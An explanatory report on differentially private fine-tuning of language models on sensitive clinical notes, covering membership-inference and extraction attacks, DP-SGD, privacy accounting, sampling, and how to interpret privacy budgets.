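# Private fine-tuning of language models on sensitive text: differential privacy, federated learning, the accuracy cost and the choice of privacy budget

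## Why fine-tuning on confidential text leaks, and what differential privacy promises

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, specific set of text. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation. It freezes the model's weights, the numbers set in pretraining, and trains only small added matrices.

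Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters the way its own doctors write them. The obvious training material is its patient notes, but law or contract may forbid sending those to an outside company. According to *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), organisations in this position tend to download an open model, often weaker than the best commercial systems, and fine-tune it on their own machines. This keeps the notes inside the hospital during training, but the finished model may still reveal what is in them when staff, patients or partner clinics use it.

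### What leaks

Each training step raises the probability that the model assigns to the exact wording of the notes. Much of what the model learns this way is general, such as the layout of a letter or the usual dose of a drug, but some of it is specific to a single patient's file. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) explain in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* that the problem is worse in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The fine-tuning set is far smaller and the model often goes through it several times, so each text has a stronger effect on the model.

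The weakest form of leak is membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, since anyone who learns that a note was in an HIV clinic's training set has learned the diagnosis. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, run a candidate note through both the fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it came from. They pick the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probability, such as an unusual drug name, and count how often it still gives them a higher probability than the pretrained model does. This happens more often for training notes than for other notes, on which the two models behave much alike. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of notes outside the training set, the attack found 42.5% of the training notes in one clinical dataset, for a Llama model with one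 billion parameters. On a second dataset, of synthetic clinical notes, it found 8.2%. Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, also found limited but measurable leakage from a model that answers clinical questions.

The fine-tuning method accounts for some of this spread. Ilić and colleagues trained the same Llama-2 model on the same news articles in two ways. Using their own attack, they identified 99.0% of the training texts after full fine-tuning and 17.6% after LoRA, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. This drop is not enough to treat LoRA as a privacy measure, because 17.6% is still far above the 1% that guessing would give. In an experiment in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), a model fine-tuned with LoRA still memorised names paired with identification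 numbers over 20 passes through the data.

Extraction attacks go further by getting the model to output text it was trained on, so the attacker no longer needs a copy of the note. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, built medical conversations around invented people with invented contact details, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Because the people did not exist, the model could not have learned in pretraining which details belonged to which name. An attacker who knew only a name then listed the 50 most likely answers for each detail. The list included the right email address in 15.9% of attempts, the right city in 15.7% and the right date of birth in 0.2%. Some of the email matches were probably guesses, since an address often follows from the name.

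Leakage from real notes can be much worse. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 primary-care patients. They then prompted it with the details an appointment reminder contains: name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice. In 95.9% of cases, the model's note contained a passage of at least 30 tokens copied from that patient's file. The generated notes also revealed diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.91 for distinguishing patients with and without a history of abortion, and 0.82 for HIV. But about 36% of the copied tokens were boilerplate, such as lists of normal findings, and the researchers had deliberately chosen patients with sensitive diagnoses and left the names in.

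A model can also reveal a person's traits without having memorised them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) separates memorisation, where a model reproduces its training text, from inference, where it works out an attribute such as age, location or occupation from cues in the text it is given. A note with the name removed may still mention a rare occupation, a small town and a daughter at a particular school. Telling memorisation from inference requires a control group, and Ronaghi and colleagues used similar patients whose notes were not in the training set. When the prompt held only public facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model's guesses were close to chance and no better for the patients it had trained on. When the prompt included the appointment details, the score was 0.22 higher for training patients than for controls, and training on their notes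 accounts for that difference.

### Where the four approaches intervene

The usual algorithm for private training, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits how far any one example can move the model and adds random noise to every training update.

Attribute suppression changes the text or the training objective to stop an adversary from inferring who wrote a passage or what traits the writer has. The hospital might replace names and dates, make an occupation or postcode less specific, or penalise the model during training whenever a second model can recover those traits.

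In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model together while each keeps its own notes and sends only model updates to be combined. But in *SoK*, a survey of privacy techniques for language models in healthcare, Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) list leakage through those updates among the main weaknesses.

With distillation, the hospital trains a teacher model on the notes and keeps it in-house, then releases a student model trained on the teacher's outputs. This protects privacy only to the extent that those outputs do not contain patients' details.

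The hospital can combine these, and often should. Only adding noise provides a mathematical guarantee, so the other three need noise somewhere in the process to have one.

### The definition

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any output by only a bounded amount. Let D be the hospital's set of notes, and let D′ be the same set with one record added or removed. Researchers call two such sets neighbouring datasets. Let M be the whole training procedure, random noise included, and let S be any collection of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

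Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

S could be the set of all models that complete "Mrs Alder tested positive for" with "HIV". The formula then limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model if Mrs Alder's record is in the training set. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, because either can be D.

The number ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data, so everyone is protected but the model learns nothing from it. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

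δ is a small slack in the guarantee. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide, explain its size through a worst case in which each record has a probability δ of giving itself away completely. With n records, an attacker can then expect to identify δn of them, so δ should be far below 1/n. For a set of 378,035 notes, that means well under 2.6 in a million. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not fail in this catastrophic way; when the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger one does. The guide also warns that some work defines neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. That guarantee is roughly twice as strong for the same ε, so two budgets are comparable only if their definitions match.

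### A worked case: the coin-flip survey

Survey researchers introduced randomised response in 1965, long before anyone defined differential privacy, to ask about things people would not otherwise admit. The hospital could use it to ask its nurses whether they have ever taken drugs from the ward. Each nurse flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the nurse flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth.

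A nurse who has taken drugs says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one who has not says yes with probability 1/4. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 3 for either answer, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. Nurses give the true answer 75% of the time, so a yes does not prove that a nurse has taken drugs.

The survey can still estimate drug use across the group. If a fraction p of the nurses have taken drugs, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 30% answer yes, the estimate of p is 10%. With 2,000 nurses the standard error is about 2 percentage points, but with 20 nurses it is about 20, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. The accuracy of private fine-tuning depends on the amount of data in the same way.

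A budget of 1.1 looks workable only because the question has two answers. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) applies the same scheme to people choosing a favourite among 3,790 emoji. At ε = ln 3, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. Raising the share of true answers to 75% takes an ε of about 9.3, which many would call very weak privacy. Cyffers concludes that intuitions from yes-or-no questions make a large ε look more dangerous than it is. The example also shows that a budget that works for one bit can be too small for richer outputs, such as a language model's.

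### Composition and post-processing

If the hospital repeats its survey a month later with fresh coins, a nurse who has taken drugs says yes both times with probability 9/16, and one who has not does so with probability 1/16. The ratio is now 9, and ε has doubled to about 2.2. This adding up of privacy losses on the same data is called composition. The simplest rule is to sum the ε's and the δ's. Fine-tuning uses the same notes over many steps, so developers calculate the single ε they report with a privacy accountant, which adds up the losses from all the steps by a tighter rule. If each procedure uses a separate group of people, the losses do not add, and the largest single ε applies to everyone. Two hospitals that train separately on their own patients can rely on this only if nobody attends both.

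Post-processing, by contrast, cannot weaken the guarantee. It covers anything done to the output of a differentially private procedure without going back to the data. The hospital can publish the model, build a chatbot on it or train another model on its output, and ε does not change. Sha and colleagues use this property to choose which layers of the model to fine-tune. They generate synthetic text once under differential privacy, then test the options on it with no further privacy loss. An attack is also post-processing, so the bound covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

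Older methods of anonymisation lack these properties. Cyffers gives the example of k-anonymity, which coarsens records until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Combining two k-anonymous releases of the same data can single a person out.

Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning what is true of patients in general. If the model learns from the notes that a certain combination of drugs treats HIV, it will associate anyone who takes that combination with HIV, including people the hospital has never treated. Ponomareva and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since a model from which nobody could infer anything would have learned nothing.

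### One note or one patient

Differential privacy's definition protects one record, and someone has to decide what counts as a record, which is called the privacy unit. Work on language models mostly uses a single sequence of tokens, so if the software cuts a long note into pieces, the guarantee may not cover even the whole note. NIST, the US standards agency, calls a unit this narrow *event-level privacy*, in which datasets are neighbours when they differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row.

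If a patient has forty notes, a guarantee for one note bounds the effect of deleting that note while the other thirty-nine stay in the training set. This matters because doctors copy text forward from visit to visit. In Ronaghi and colleagues' data, which had about 14 notes per patient, 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. A model could learn such a passage from any of those notes.

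A standard result, group privacy, converts a per-note guarantee into a much weaker per-patient one. If a procedure is ε-private for one note, it is kε-private for a patient with k notes. For this patient, with 40 notes, ε = 1 per note becomes ε = 40, and e^40 is an 18-digit number. δ also increases. In a worked example by Ponomareva and colleagues, each user contributes up to 20 examples, and training with ε = 2 and δ = 10^-24 per example gives each user a guarantee of ε = 40 and a δ of about 5 in a million.

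Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that some people contribute far more records than others, and they give patients with several records as an example. In their collection of Enron emails, the median sender wrote 2 of the training emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. In a hospital, chronically ill patients have the longest files, so a note-level guarantee protects them least. For DP-SGD, there are tighter ways to convert a note-level guarantee into a patient-level one than multiplying the privacy budget by the number of notes, and the hospital can also cap the number of notes per patient. Or it can make the patient the unit from the start, by sampling patients instead of notes and limiting the combined influence of each patient's notes.

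Even a guarantee for each patient may not fully protect everyone mentioned in the records. A child's record may state that the mother has HIV, and the guarantee counts that sentence as the child's data, not the mother's.

### What the base model already contains

The formula compares fine-tuning on D with fine-tuning on D′ from the same base model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning notes. If a patient's phone number or illness was on a public web page used in pretraining, the hospital can fine-tune at a very small ε and still release a model that reproduces that information.

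An attacker can also use fine-tuning to extract personal data that a model memorised in pretraining. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which access to a fine-tuning service amplified this leakage. Cyffers argues that if private data also appears in the pretraining text, the privacy calculation has to include pretraining. A hospital that downloads an open model often cannot check whether its data appears there.

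## Theory: how gradient clipping and noise produce the guarantee

Suppose the hospital has 50,000 notes and treats each note as one record. It fine-tunes for 500 steps on batches of about 1,000 notes, which is about ten passes through the data, and sets δ to 10^-5, half of 1/50,000. DP-SGD can give this run a privacy guarantee because it changes each training step. The algorithm's present form comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016).

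### One training step

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per trained parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on a text rises fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of texts and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD does this instead:

1. Put each note in the batch with probability q = 1,000/50,000 = 2%, independently of the other notes.
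2. Compute a separate gradient for each note in the batch.
3. Scale down any gradient longer than a limit C until its length is C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
6. Divide by 1,000 and update the parameters.

Without clipping, one note could change the summed gradient by any amount. A note about a very rare disease might have a gradient fifty times longer than a routine note's, and no fixed amount of noise can hide a contribution of unlimited size. Clipping limits each note's gradient to a length of at most C, so adding or removing a note changes the sum by at most C.

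DP-SGD clips each note's gradient separately, so in a batch of 1,000 notes, one note changes the average by at most C/1,000. Many developers already clip gradients to keep training stable, but they clip the batch average. One extreme note could then reverse the direction of the clipped average, a change of up to 2C, so this method would need about 2,000 times more noise for the same guarantee.

Clipping without noise gives no guarantee either. Differential privacy has to hold against an attacker who knows every note except Mrs Alder's. If training had no randomness, this attacker could run it with and without her note and check which result matches the released model. With noise, training could produce the released model in both cases, and the noise multiplier σ determines how much the two probabilities differ.

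The noise is proportional to the clipping threshold C, so doubling C doubles both the largest contribution and the noise that hides it. ε therefore does not depend on C, as Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) show in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, but accuracy does. If C is too small, the average of the clipped gradients can point in a very different direction from the true average. If it is too large, the noise grows for no benefit. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

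In the last step, the hospital divides by the expected batch size rather than the number of notes drawn. Including Mrs Alder's note would raise the actual number by one, so using that number would reveal something about her. The update is post-processing, so the hospital can use the noisy gradient in any optimiser, such as Adam, without weakening the guarantee.

### Why random sampling lowers the loss

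Suppose that C = 1 and σ = 1 in one step, and that the attacker subtracts the contributions of all the other notes. Measuring what remains along the direction of Mrs Alder's gradient gives a single number z. If her note is not in the batch, z comes from a bell curve centred on 0, and if it is, from one centred on 1. The privacy loss at z is the logarithm of how many times more likely z is when her note is in the dataset than when it is not.

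If every note were in every batch, the privacy loss at z would be z − 1/2, which is 0.5 at z = 1. With 2% sampling, each batch has only a 2% chance of including her note, so the loss at z = 1 is ln(0.98 + 0.02·e^0.5), or about 0.013. This is almost forty times smaller because the attacker cannot tell whether her note was in the batch.

Sampling helps much less with large losses. At z = 5.5, it only reduces the loss from 5 to about 1.4. Large losses become common when σ is small, so sampling gives little protection to a run with little noise. Ponomareva and colleagues likewise note that, under the general rule, the benefit of sampling weakens exponentially as the step's privacy loss grows.

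### Adding up 500 steps

Each step uses fresh noise, so the privacy losses of the steps add. A run is (ε, δ)-private if the total loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. A privacy accountant calculates how likely large totals are, and a more precise accountant gives a smaller ε for the same training run at the same δ.

Adding up the guarantees of the individual steps gives a valid but loose bound on the total privacy loss. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that this method uses only the range of possible losses, not how likely each one is. In practice, many steps have a slightly negative loss, which cancels part of the positive ones, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues got a tighter bound by tracking the noise distribution. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10^-5, their method gave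 ε = 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best general rule available to them.

Their method is now part of Rényi accounting. It measures each step with an average that gives more weight to large losses as a number α, the order, increases. For whole-number orders, Yang (2025), in *DP-Adam-AC*, gives the value for one step as

R(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ (α choose j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(α−j) · e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)), summed over j from 0 to α.

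These values add across steps. The accountant converts the total to a privacy budget with

ε = T·R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

where T is the number of steps, and it reports the smallest ε over all the orders it tries. For the hospital's run, α = 6 works best. One step has R = 0.00277, so 500 steps come to 1.38. The second term is 2.30, which makes ε about 3.7. Orders 5 and 7 both give about 3.9.

A shortcut uses the central limit theorem. After many steps the total loss is close to a bell curve, and the whole run behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise. A number μ describes how easy the two cases are to tell apart:

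μ = (B/n) · √(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where B is the batch size and n the number of records. For the hospital, μ = 0.02 × √(500 × 1.718), or about 0.59. The exact formula for Gaussian noise, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then links ε and δ:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

With δ = 10^-5 this gives ε of about 2.4, compared with 3.7 from Rényi accounting. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) found in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* that the Gaussian shortcut can seriously understate ε and that Rényi accounting overstates it. Their accountant uses the privacy loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible privacy loss in one step. It combines the distributions for all steps with a fast Fourier transform and produces upper and lower bounds on ε that are almost equal.

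Ponomareva and colleagues give accountant results for a run with a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10^-6, which makes it possible to check the shortcut:

| Method | ε after 1 pass (200 steps) | ε after 100 passes (20,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian shortcut | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| Privacy loss distribution | 0.59 | 4.62 |
| Rényi accounting | 1.2 | 4.95 |

The shortcut underestimates ε by more than a third after 200 steps and by about 3% after 20,000. The hospital's 500 steps are nearer the short run, so its true ε is probably somewhat above 2.4 but well below 3.7. The hospital should report a figure from a numerical accountant, because the shortcut understates the privacy loss. More precise accounting can also improve the model's accuracy by allowing more training. According to Gopi and colleagues, reducing the calculated ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many passes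 through the data for the same budget.

### The sampling that proofs assume and the shuffling that code does

All of these figures assume that each note enters each batch independently, which is known as Poisson sampling. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Poisson batches vary in size, which training software and chips handle poorly, and drawing records at random is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory. Abadi and colleagues shuffled in practice but assumed Poisson sampling in their proof. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) reports that most implementations still shuffle but give the privacy figure calculated for Poisson sampling.

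Shuffling can give a much weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared the two over a single pass of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10^-6. With Poisson sampling ε was below 1.96, but with shuffling it was above 10.99, almost the same as for processing the records in a fixed order. Under shuffling, every batch has the same size and each record appears exactly once per pass, so an attacker who knows the other records can use the batches without the target to help work out which batch contains it. The other batches don't help with this under Poisson sampling.

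For the hospital, ten passes in a fixed order amount to ten Gaussian releases with no benefit from sampling, so ε is about 18. Shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, so 18 is also a safe upper bound for a shuffled run. The true value may be much lower, but the hospital cannot simply quote 2.4 or 3.7.

Two sampling methods can close the gap. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) analyses truncated Poisson sampling, which draws random batches and then pads or cuts them to a fixed size. Google used it to train a one-billion-parameter model, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that padding took up less than 2% of each batch. Random allocation instead assigns each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. In *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026), Feldman and Shenfeld write that with Gaussian noise its guarantees are slightly better than those of Poisson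 sampling in nearly all settings, and they provide a fast accountant for it. The hospital's 50,000 notes fit in memory, so it has little reason to shuffle them and report a guarantee calculated for Poisson sampling.

No sampling scheme removes the need for noise. Ertan and van Dijk proved that in one shuffled pass of M batches, either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or a worst-case attacker does much better than guessing. With the hospital's 50 batches per pass, the threshold is 0.36. Below it, the attacker could decide whether a note was in the training set with false positive and false negative rates both at about 29% or lower, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold falls slowly as M grows and is still 0.19 for a million batches. A similar limit holds for Poisson sampling. The hospital's σ of 1 is above the threshold, but this alone does not make the run private. Ertan and van Dijk attribute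 the limit to the standard assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update, whereas a hospital would normally release only the finished model.

### Noise against signal

The noise that protects Mrs Alder also pushes the model in random directions. DP-SGD adds independent noise to each of the d trained parameters, so the total length of the noise grows with √d. After division by the batch size, it is about

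σC·√d / B.

With a million trained parameters, a plausible number for LoRA on a small model, the noise has a length of 1 × C × 1,000/1,000 = C. With a billion, as in full fine-tuning of a small language model, its length is about 32C. Before noise is added, the averaged gradient has a length of at most C, and usually much less, because the notes' gradients point in different directions. Each update in full fine-tuning is therefore nearly all noise.

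Training can still work because noise partly cancels over many steps. Suppose, optimistically, that the averaged gradient has length C and points the same way every time. Over 500 steps the signal adds up to 500C, while the noise grows only by a factor of √500, or about 22. The signal is 22 times the noise for a million parameters, but only 0.7 times the noise for a billion.

Larger batches improve the ratio of signal to noise, up to a point. If the hospital raises the batch size to 4,000 and keeps ten passes, it takes 125 steps. By the Gaussian shortcut, raising σ to 1.67 then keeps ε the same. The noise per step falls from C to 0.42C, and over the whole run the signal is 27 times the noise instead of 22. Even if every step used all 50,000 notes, the ratio could not exceed μn/√d, which is 29 here, so most of the gain comes from the first increases in batch size. Abadi and colleagues got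 their best results on small image classifiers with batches of about √n, which would be only 224 notes here, because small batches allowed more passes. For language models, the VaultGemma report calls large batches a necessity.

Training on more notes raises the best accuracy the model can reach. With 500,000 notes and batches of 10,000, the sampling rate, the number of steps and σ can all stay the same, but the noise per step falls tenfold. The hospital should also lower δ to 10^-6, which raises ε from 2.4 to only about 2.7. The benefit of more data matches the theory for simpler models. Ponomareva and colleagues report that when the error function is convex (bowl-shaped), the best private algorithms have an excess error proportional to √d/(εn), apart from logarithmic factors. Language models are not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but it explains why a small clinic needs a larger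 ε than a national keyboard maker to reach the same accuracy.

Full fine-tuning does better than this count suggests. In 2021 Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that larger pretrained language models often kept more of their accuracy under DP-SGD than smaller ones, even though noise was added to more parameters. In 2022 Li, Liu and colleagues proposed that this happens because the gradients lie mostly in a small number of directions during fine-tuning. If there were 1,000 such directions, the noise within them would have a length of 0.03C whether the model had a million parameters or a billion. The rest of the noise would move the model in directions that hardly affect its error on the task.

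Researchers disagree about how much harm the remaining noise does. Sha and colleagues argue that even small random changes can damage what a large model learned in pretraining, and they got better accuracy by training only the layers that tolerate noise. LoRA also helps by reducing d. Zhao and colleagues, who trained LoRA matrices privately, report that noise also interferes with their optimiser, AdamW. It takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large, and noise makes all the gradients look large. The model then learns more slowly, which hurts most where it had the most left to learn.

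### The cost of trying several settings

Fine-tuning rarely works well on the first attempt, so developers try several learning rates, clipping limits and batch sizes and keep the best model. Each attempt uses the private notes, and the choice of model depends on the results of every attempt, so reporting only the ε of the chosen run understates the privacy loss.

If the hospital counts ten full runs of its example as one long procedure, μ rises by a factor of √10 to 1.85, and ε rises from 2.4 to about 9. To keep ε at 2.4 across all ten, it would have to raise σ to about 2.5 in every run. Abadi and colleagues point out that this much noise is unnecessary, because the hospital releases only the best model and there are methods that count less privacy loss in that case.

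The hospital can also avoid most of the privacy loss from tuning by choosing settings on public medical text or, as Sha and colleagues did, on differentially private synthetic notes. Reporting σ as a multiple of C makes it easier to reuse settings from other projects, because a good value for C varies with the model and the data. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that some researchers report the noise without dividing by C, and entering that figure in a privacy accountant gives the wrong ε.

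### Memory and compute

DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each note in order to clip it, whereas ordinary training software adds the gradients together as it computes them. At four bytes per number, a thousand gradients take 4 gigabytes for a million parameters and 4 terabytes for a billion. The usual solution is to process a few notes at a time, clip their gradients, add them to a running total and discard them. This saves memory but can leave some of the chip's parallel capacity unused. Ponomareva and colleagues call the separate gradients the slowest part of DP-SGD.

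Some shortcuts break the guarantee. To save memory, Yang's algorithm splits the batch into small groups and clips the combined gradient of each group. It clips the gradient of a group of m notes to mC but scales the noise to a limit of C. One extreme note can reverse the whole group's gradient and so change the sum by nearly 2mC. The algorithm also sets C from the lengths of recent private gradients without adding noise to them, and its accountant omits this leak. The resulting ε is therefore not a valid bound. Combining gradients before clipping is sound when they all belong to one privacy unit, such as the notes of one patient under a patient-level guarantee.

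## Theory: what a privacy budget allows an attacker to learn

The ε that an accountant produces limits what anyone can learn from the finished model. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether Mrs Alder's note was in the training set. The hospital serves five million people and trained on one note each from 50,000 of them, so before seeing the model the insurer puts the chance at 1%.

### How far a belief can move

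A chance of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies those odds by a ratio: how likely training was to produce this model with her note, divided by how likely it was without it. If δ = 0, differential privacy keeps the ratio at or below e^ε, so

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before.

At ε = 1 the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a chance of 2.7%. The highest possible chance is 6.9% at ε = 2 and 96.8% at ε = 8.

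The limit is looser if the insurer already knows that her note is in the data and wants to learn the diagnosis. Changing the diagnosis amounts to removing one note and adding another, so the odds between two diagnoses can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 1, a 1% suspicion of HIV can rise to 6.9%.

For a diagnosis, the insurer's starting belief also has to be chosen carefully, because ε does not limit what the insurer learns about HIV patients in general. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by comparing what an attacker believes after seeing the real release with what the same attacker would believe if someone had first replaced the person's record with a fixed one. ε limits only the part of the inference that depends on the person's own record.

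The odds rule rests on assumptions about the attacker. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) states them, then uses a version of the rule to derive a budget from a tolerable risk. The attacker must know how the noise works, which is reasonable to assume if the hospital publishes its method. The attacker's beliefs about everyone else must also not depend on Mrs Alder. This fails in a small dataset if the attacker knows the total number of cancer cases, because her diagnosis then affects what the other patients' diagnoses must be. It also fails if her husband and daughter would be in the data whenever she is, because the attacker can then detect her through three people's notes.

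### How well a test can work

The hospital does not know what the insurer believes beforehand. A second interpretation of ε avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker runs a test on the model, and the test outputs "in" or "out". The false positive rate is how often the test outputs "in" when the patient's note was not in the data, and the true positive rate is how often it outputs "in" when the note was in the data.

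The limit comes straight from the definition of differential privacy. Let S be the set of all models for which the test answers "in". The definition then gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

At a false positive rate of 1%, no test can detect more than 2.7% of training notes when ε = 1. Jawad and colleagues' attack detected 42.5% of one clinical dataset at the same false positive rate, on a model trained without noise. The formula gives a limit below 100% only when ε is less than about 4.6, and at ε = 8 it gives 2,981%. Letting S be the models for which the test returns "out" gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 this is 99.97%.

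The formula has to hold for every algorithm with the given ε and δ, including some that leak far more than DP-SGD does, so it can overstate the risk from DP-SGD. If the risk were as high as the formula suggests, much of the field would have a problem, because deep-learning researchers commonly accept any ε below 10, as Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*.

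### Trade-off curves and Gaussian differential privacy

The Gaussian mechanism, the simplest algorithm with Gaussian noise, computes a result and adds the noise once. Suppose its noise gives exactly ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5. As in a single training step, the attacker's best test uses one number, z, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 if Mrs Alder's note was left out and on μ, here about 1.67, if it was included. To keep false positives at 1%, the attacker can answer "in" only when z is above 2.33. When the note was included, this happens about 25% of the time, so the attacker detects at most about 25% of training notes, rather than 99.97%.

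The gap arises because a single pair of ε and δ describes only a small part of what the mechanism guarantees. The same noise also satisfies ε = 2.5 with δ = 0.13. At a 1% false positive rate, this pair gives the correct limit of 12.2% + 13.3%, or about 25%, even though a δ of 0.13 on its own could mean exposing one record in eight outright. The pair with ε = 8 gives the exact limit only at a false positive rate of about one in 100 million.

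Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed keeping the whole picture. Their trade-off curve f gives, for each false positive rate, the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach. An algorithm is f-differentially private if no test for any neighbouring datasets does better than f. It satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling the two bell curves apart from one draw. The limit is then

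true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%.

The following table applies both limits at a 1% false positive rate, using μ values from *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025). The belief column treats δ as zero.

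| ε (δ = 10^-5) | Highest belief from a 1% start | Detection limit from ε and δ alone | μ | Detection limit with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.27 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 7.4% | 0.50 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 54.6% | 0.92 | 8.0% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 99.97% | 1.67 | 25% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.996% | 2.00 | 37% |

An attacker's beliefs usually change much less than the table's second column suggests. With Gaussian noise at ε = 8, the insurer's odds on Mrs Alder rise by a factor of about 4 in the median run that includes her note, which raises its belief from 1% to 3.9%. The odds rise by a factor of more than e^8 in about 4 out of 100,000 such runs. That is four times δ, so δ is not the probability that the ε bound fails here.

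The hospital's run from the previous section had a μ of about 0.59 by the Gaussian shortcut, which caps detection at about 4%. The ε of 2.4 that corresponds to the same μ gives a cap of 11%, and the ε of 3.7 from Rényi accounting gives 40%. The true cap is probably a little above 4%, because the shortcut understates the privacy loss in short runs. All three figures assume Poisson sampling.

### What to report instead of ε

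Gomez and colleagues argue that developers should report μ. They use a numerical accountant to compute the trade-off curve of the actual run, then find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve allows the attacker at least as high a true positive rate at every false positive rate. Unlike the shortcut, this method never understates the privacy loss. Reporting μ also makes runs with different δ's comparable. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10^-9 (μ = 1.26) is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^-5 (μ = 1.31), despite its larger ε.

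The Gaussian curve fits DP-SGD closely when there are enough noise and steps. Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb is a σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. Under those conditions, reporting μ overstates an attacker's largest advantage by at most two percentage points. The hospital has 500 steps but a σ of 1, so it should check the fit. Some algorithms have no useful μ. If a developer can prove only a single pair of ε and δ, with δ above zero, no finite μ follows from it.

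Terada, Ito and colleagues (*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, 2026) object that readers who know ε cannot interpret μ, and that a Gaussian curve can be a poor fit for other kinds of noise. They propose reporting the ε that, with δ = 0, gives the same detection limit at a stated false positive rate. For Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5, the equivalent ε is about 3.2 at a 1% false positive rate. Their main example is the 2020 US Census, for which the Census Bureau announced an ε of 19.61. They traced that figure to the sum of separately rounded budgets for people and housing units; converting the combined guarantee to ε once gives about 17.4. The equivalent ε is 4.25 at a 1% false positive rate and 2.94 at 5%.

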